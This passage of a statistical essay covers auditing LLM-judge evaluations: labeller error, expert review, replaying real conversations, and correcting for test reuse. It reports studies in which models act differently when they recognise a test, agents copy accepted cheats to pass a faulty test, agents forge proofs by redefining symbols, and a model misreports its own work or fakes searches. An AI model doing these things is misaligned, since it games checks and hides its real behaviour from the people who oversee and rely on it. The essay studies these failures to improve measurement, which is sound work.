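The same essay objects that blind labelling leaves people without support on a demanding task, and that they revise their criteria as they go. Evidence can provide some of that support. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI when shown its label, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when shown only search results and evidence. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), experts decide which pieces of information a good answer needs, and a model checks whether each answer contains them. The model can still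 make matching errors, so its matches need an audit too, but a person can more easily judge whether an answer contains a given fact than how good the answer is.

### Several labellers or one expert

Repeated labelling works if people make different mistakes. If three labellers each miss a fifth of the failures independently, their majority vote misses 10.4% of failures, which cuts the bias in the running example from 4.75 points to 2.5. If they all miss the same difficult failures, the majority vote still misses 20% and the bias stays the same.

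Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated coders who tend to err on the same difficult items. They applied the usual correction, using the majority vote of two coders as the reference label and breaking ties at random. In three scenarios of increasing difficulty, 95% intervals for the mean contained the true value 82%, 57% and 43% of the time.

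The average bias was below one point in every scenario, so bias in one direction can't explain the low coverage. The estimates varied far more than the intervals allowed, probably because the simulated coders' error rates changed from one repetition to the next. These differences average out over 1,000 repetitions, but not in a real audit, which has a single team of labellers.

Chew and Williams's remedy is to send a random subset of the labelled outputs to an expert and apply the correction twice. Let $V_i$ be 1 if the expert reviews labelled output $i$, $\rho_i$ the known probability of that review, and $A_i$ the expert's verdict. A model $h(Z_i)$ predicts that verdict from the ordinary labels, the judge's score and anything else on record. The estimate is

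$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Bigl[m(X_i) + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\{h(Z_i)-m(X_i)\} + \frac{R_iV_i}{\pi_i\rho_i}\{A_i-h(Z_i)\}\Bigr].$$

The last term corrects the labellers the way the middle term corrects the judge. Suppose an expert reviews 100 of the 400 labelled outputs. The labellers passed 81 of these and failed 19, and the expert finds that 5 of the passes are really failures. Each reviewed output represents four labelled ones, so the labellers passed about 20 too many, and the estimate falls from 81% to 76%. Even without the judge, combining the biased labels with the expert's 100 verdicts gives a margin of about 5.5 points, compared with 8.3 for the verdicts alone.

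In the simulations, this method's intervals for the mean contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. Compared with using the expert verdicts alone, the method reduced the typical error by 19% in the easiest scenario and 12% in the middle one. The error was about the same in the hardest scenario, where the ordinary labels added little information.

Chew and Williams recommend reviewing disagreements between labellers at a higher rate, but also giving every agreed case some chance of review. An expert who sees only disagreements will never find the failures that all the labellers missed.

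Expert review still assumes that the experts' labels are correct. When Chew and Williams made the simulated expert wrong 5% of the time, with errors related to the main covariate, coverage for a regression slope fell from 94% to 78%. If no expert is reliable enough, *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) offers a method that works with several fallible labels per item, but it depends on further assumptions that the sampling design can't guarantee.

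### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks can be scored without human judgment. A program can run code against tests or compare a number with a calculated answer, and it will apply the same rule to every system. But if the rule or the reference answer is wrong, every correct output on that question counts as a failure.

Slonim and colleagues found outdated reference answers in a benchmark of questions about satellite data. Of the 44 questions they used, four had answers that no longer matched the data, because the imagery had been reprocessed or, in one case, the boundary of a protected area had moved. Had they not updated these answers, a system that answered every question correctly from current data would have scored 91%. Automatic checks also cover only what someone has specified, so code can pass all its tests and still contain a flaw.

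### How wrong the labels would have to be

When nobody knows the labellers' error rates, the evaluator can report results for a range of them, as with skipped outputs. The Rogan-Gladen formula, applied to the labellers instead of the judge, gives the true pass rate:

$$\theta^* = \frac{E[Y]-f}{1-f-g}.$$

The table uses the running example and assumes that labellers never reject a good output.

| Share of failures that labellers miss | True pass rate | Interval |
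| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 81% | 78% to 84% |
| 10% | 79% | 75% to 83% |
| 20% | 76% | 72% to 81% |
| 30% | 73% | 68% to 78% |

If labellers may also reject up to 5% of good outputs, their errors could make the measured pass rate either too high or too low. With a miss rate between 0% and 20%, the true pass rate could be between 76% and 85%, or between 72% and 89% after allowing for sampling error. More labels would narrow the second range only as far as the first.

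After allowing for sampling error, the claim that the pass rate exceeds 75% holds only if labellers miss no more than about 10% of failures. At that rate, roughly ten of the 324 passes in the sample would be wrong. An expert could estimate the actual number by reviewing a random subset of those passes.

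## When the system responds to the test or to the judge

Even perfect reference labels describe only the outputs that the system produced during the evaluation. In the running example, people pass 81% of those outputs, and most readers will take that figure as a forecast of how the system will perform in ordinary use. That forecast requires two further assumptions, which causal inference makes explicit. Choosing at random which outputs people label does not guarantee that these assumptions hold.

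Consistency here means that the recorded outcome is the outcome under the treatment the claim is about, and is unrelated to whether an estimate is consistent. The assumption fails if patients take a drug reliably in a trial, where nurses remind them, but not at home. No interference means that one person's outcome does not depend on anyone else's treatment. It fails for vaccines, which also protect the neighbours of the people who get them.

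Let $Y_i(\text{test})$ be the correct verdict on what the system does with case $i$ in an evaluation, and $Y_i(\text{use})$ the correct verdict on what it would do with the same case in real use. Then

$$E[Y(\text{use})] = E[Y(\text{test})] + E[Y(\text{use}) - Y(\text{test})].$$

An audit estimates the first term on the right. Every labelled output comes from the evaluation, so the labels carry no information about the second term.

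If the evaluator fixes the outputs before drawing the sample, the interval keeps its usual coverage for the tested batch, even if the system recognised the test or one agent copied another. The proof that a wrong judge causes no bias treats the outputs as fixed and relies only on how the sample is drawn, so it doesn't matter why the system produced those outputs.

### Signs that models recognise tests

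OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), one of the card's headline findings is that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of samples from the older model at high reasoning effort.

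Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a measure closer to what an auditor needs. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect on behaviour.

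Without those, the range of possible pass rates in real use is wide. Suppose awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the outputs in the running example, and the pass rate was 81% both for those outputs and for the other 57%. The unaffected outputs contribute 46 points. The affected outputs could all fail or all pass in real use, so the pass rate there could be anywhere from 46% to 89%.

Some experiments do measure an effect of test awareness on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an artificial environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Eval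 Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes a more direct intervention, in which deleting a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour and inserting such reasoning reduced it.

An audit of Fable 5.2 with the extra line and 400 labels would put the cheating rate between about 4.5% and 9.5%. With 10,000 labels, the interval would be 6.5% to 7.5%. Neither interval comes near the 34% rate without the line, which is not the rate in real use either, because the environment looked artificial even then. For the same reason, it is only weakly reassuring when adding a cue doesn't change the rate. Fable 5.1 may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test both with and without the cue.

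In September, OpenAI added a similar warning to the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Sampling real use

A random sample of outputs from real use avoids the problem because it records the behaviour we want to measure, but those outputs exist only after release. As a substitute, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

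The study checked whether such replays look like tests by having GPT-5.2 produce transcripts under several conditions. Separate calls to the same model then classified each transcript as a test or real use, and monitors searched the reasoning for signs of awareness of being tested.

| Share of transcripts | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
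| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The false alarms in real use came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Replays also correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by at least half from one release to the next. A standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay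 software and the live product.

Privacy limits which conversations can be sampled. The replays used de-identified conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The excluded conversations had a sampling probability of zero. A language model did all the grading, so both the forecasts and the rates after release are raw judge scores. Correcting them would require people to read some of the conversations, which calls for consent or very careful redaction.

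Outside auditors have no such logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

Replays are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Agents are also harder to replay because their tools have to be simulated. When a language model simulated the tools for coding sessions inside OpenAI, a detector mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and similar help raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

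### Agents that copy one another

Most evaluations run each agent alone, but deployed agents increasingly read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests, so an agent that made the wrong test pass was cheating. Honest agents failed the test or reported it.

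Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The agents worked for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Influence may not explain all of that gap. A problem that is easy to cheat on makes both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat, and on one of the two problems none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a related doubt about a real case in which agents picked up exploits from a message board, since the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

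Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence of causation because they changed only what an agent saw. When the team's record included one cheat labelled "accepted", GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of runs instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 4% cheated if the record held only honest work and 94% if it held an accepted cheat. If half the agents in a deployment see an accepted cheat, these figures imply a rate of about 49%. The fraction that sees one depends on how the team shares its work and how soon an agent first cheats. The evaluator can't learn that fraction from any number of labels on isolated agents, and so has to run teams like the ones people will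 deploy.

If a judge's verdicts go into a shared record, a wrong verdict can change what the agents do next. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Labels collected afterwards can correct the score, but they can't undo the verdict's effect on the agents' behaviour.

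The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case at Google DeepMind. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

### Computing the variance by team

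For a claim about teams in general, agents that influence one another are not independent cases. The evaluator should sample whole teams, label some outputs from each, and treat the team as the unit. With $G$ teams of equal size and $n$ labels spread evenly over them, the variance of the pass rate is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the teams' true pass rates and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of labels within a team.

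Suppose the 10,000 outputs in the running example come from 40 teams of 250 agents, and 30% of the variance in the labels lies between teams. With ten labels per team, the margin is 7.4 points, almost twice the 3.8 that the textbook formula gives for 400 labels. Labelling all 10,000 outputs would reduce the margin only to 6.7, while running 80 teams and labelling five outputs from each would reduce it to 5.7.

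The evaluator can compute a corrected score for each team and use the spread of those scores instead of estimating the two variances separately. With few teams the multiplier also has to rise, from 1.96 to 2.20 for 12 teams. Vaid's networks contained thousands of agents, but there were only 12 networks, so the study had little power to tell whether cheating spreads further in loosely knit networks (34%) than in clustered ones (26%). If all the agents share one library, they form a single team, and the evaluator can't estimate from the data how another team would differ.

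### Choosing the outputs that a judge prefers

Developers also use judges to improve what they release. In best-of-$n$ selection, a system generates $n$ answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so selection favors overrated answers as well as good ones.

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, and the error averages zero. Among the selected answers it averages

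$$E[\text{error} \mid \text{selected}] = c_n\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}},$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, 1.03 for four and 2.51 for 100. If the two standard deviations are equal, half of the apparent improvement is error. With four candidates the judge overrates the selected answer by 0.73 standard deviations, and with 100 by 1.77. A correction learned from unselected answers would subtract nothing.

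Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much answer quality improves when a judge selects among candidates, using 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the dataset supplied reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Selecting by the judge's score captured 21.0% of the quality gain that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

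The overall correlation is misleading here because most of the variance is between prompts, 74% for the judge scores and 81% for the reference scores. Both scores are low on prompts where all the answers are poor, but that doesn't help to choose among four answers to the same prompt. Based on these figures, a regression over all the answers would predict about twice the true difference in quality between two answers to the same prompt.

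The judge also gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs. Asking it directly which of two answers was better helped a great deal. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. (The pairs included 500 easy ones, in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful.)

### Old corrections and fresh audits

Suppose the developer in the running example releases only the 9,000 outputs that the judge passed. Their raw score is 100%, but people would pass only 87.8% of them. The earlier nine-point correction gives 91%, which is too high because the filter kept every output that the judge wrongly passed and dropped those it wrongly failed. Estimating a separate human pass rate for each verdict would give the correct 87.8%, because this filter uses only the verdict.

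Training against the judge removes that protection, because it changes the answers. (Landesberg studied only a single round of selection, not repeated optimisation.) Suppose a system has learned to write wrong answers in a style that the judge passes, so that the judge passes every answer but people would pass only 70%. Subtracting the nine-point correction still gives an estimate of 91%, and using the separate pass rates still gives 87.8%.

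A fresh audit of 400 outputs, drawn after the selection or training, works in both situations. For the trained system, its estimate averages 70%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. The judge adds no precision because it now passes everything.

The labellers have to check the work itself, because the system's account of it may be wrong too. peralice at first thought the graders' accusations against Fable 5.2 were false alarms. The model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code.

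### The same labels, release after release

An audit is fresh only until somebody acts on its result. Reusing it is tempting when an answer key or a test program supplies the labels, because the same 400 prompts can then be used to score every new version at no cost.

Suppose each update shifts the measured pass rate on those prompts by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one point, without changing true quality. A developer who keeps only the updates that raise the score gains an average of 0.4 points per update tried. After ten tries, the score is on average four points too high, which is more than the 3.8-point margin from 400 labels. Cross-fitting doesn't prevent this, because the developer chose the updates after seeing the results on every fold.

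It helps if an auditor holds the labels and tells the developer only whether each version beat a threshold fixed in advance. Each submitted version can then depend only on the earlier yes-or-no answers, so with ten submissions there are at most $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$ versions the auditor could see. Dividing the 5% error rate by 1,023 gives an interval that allows for all of them, with a margin of about eight points by the normal formula. Drawing 400 new cases for the final version brings the margin back to 3.8 points, and the auditor can give the old cases to the developer for the next round of tuning.
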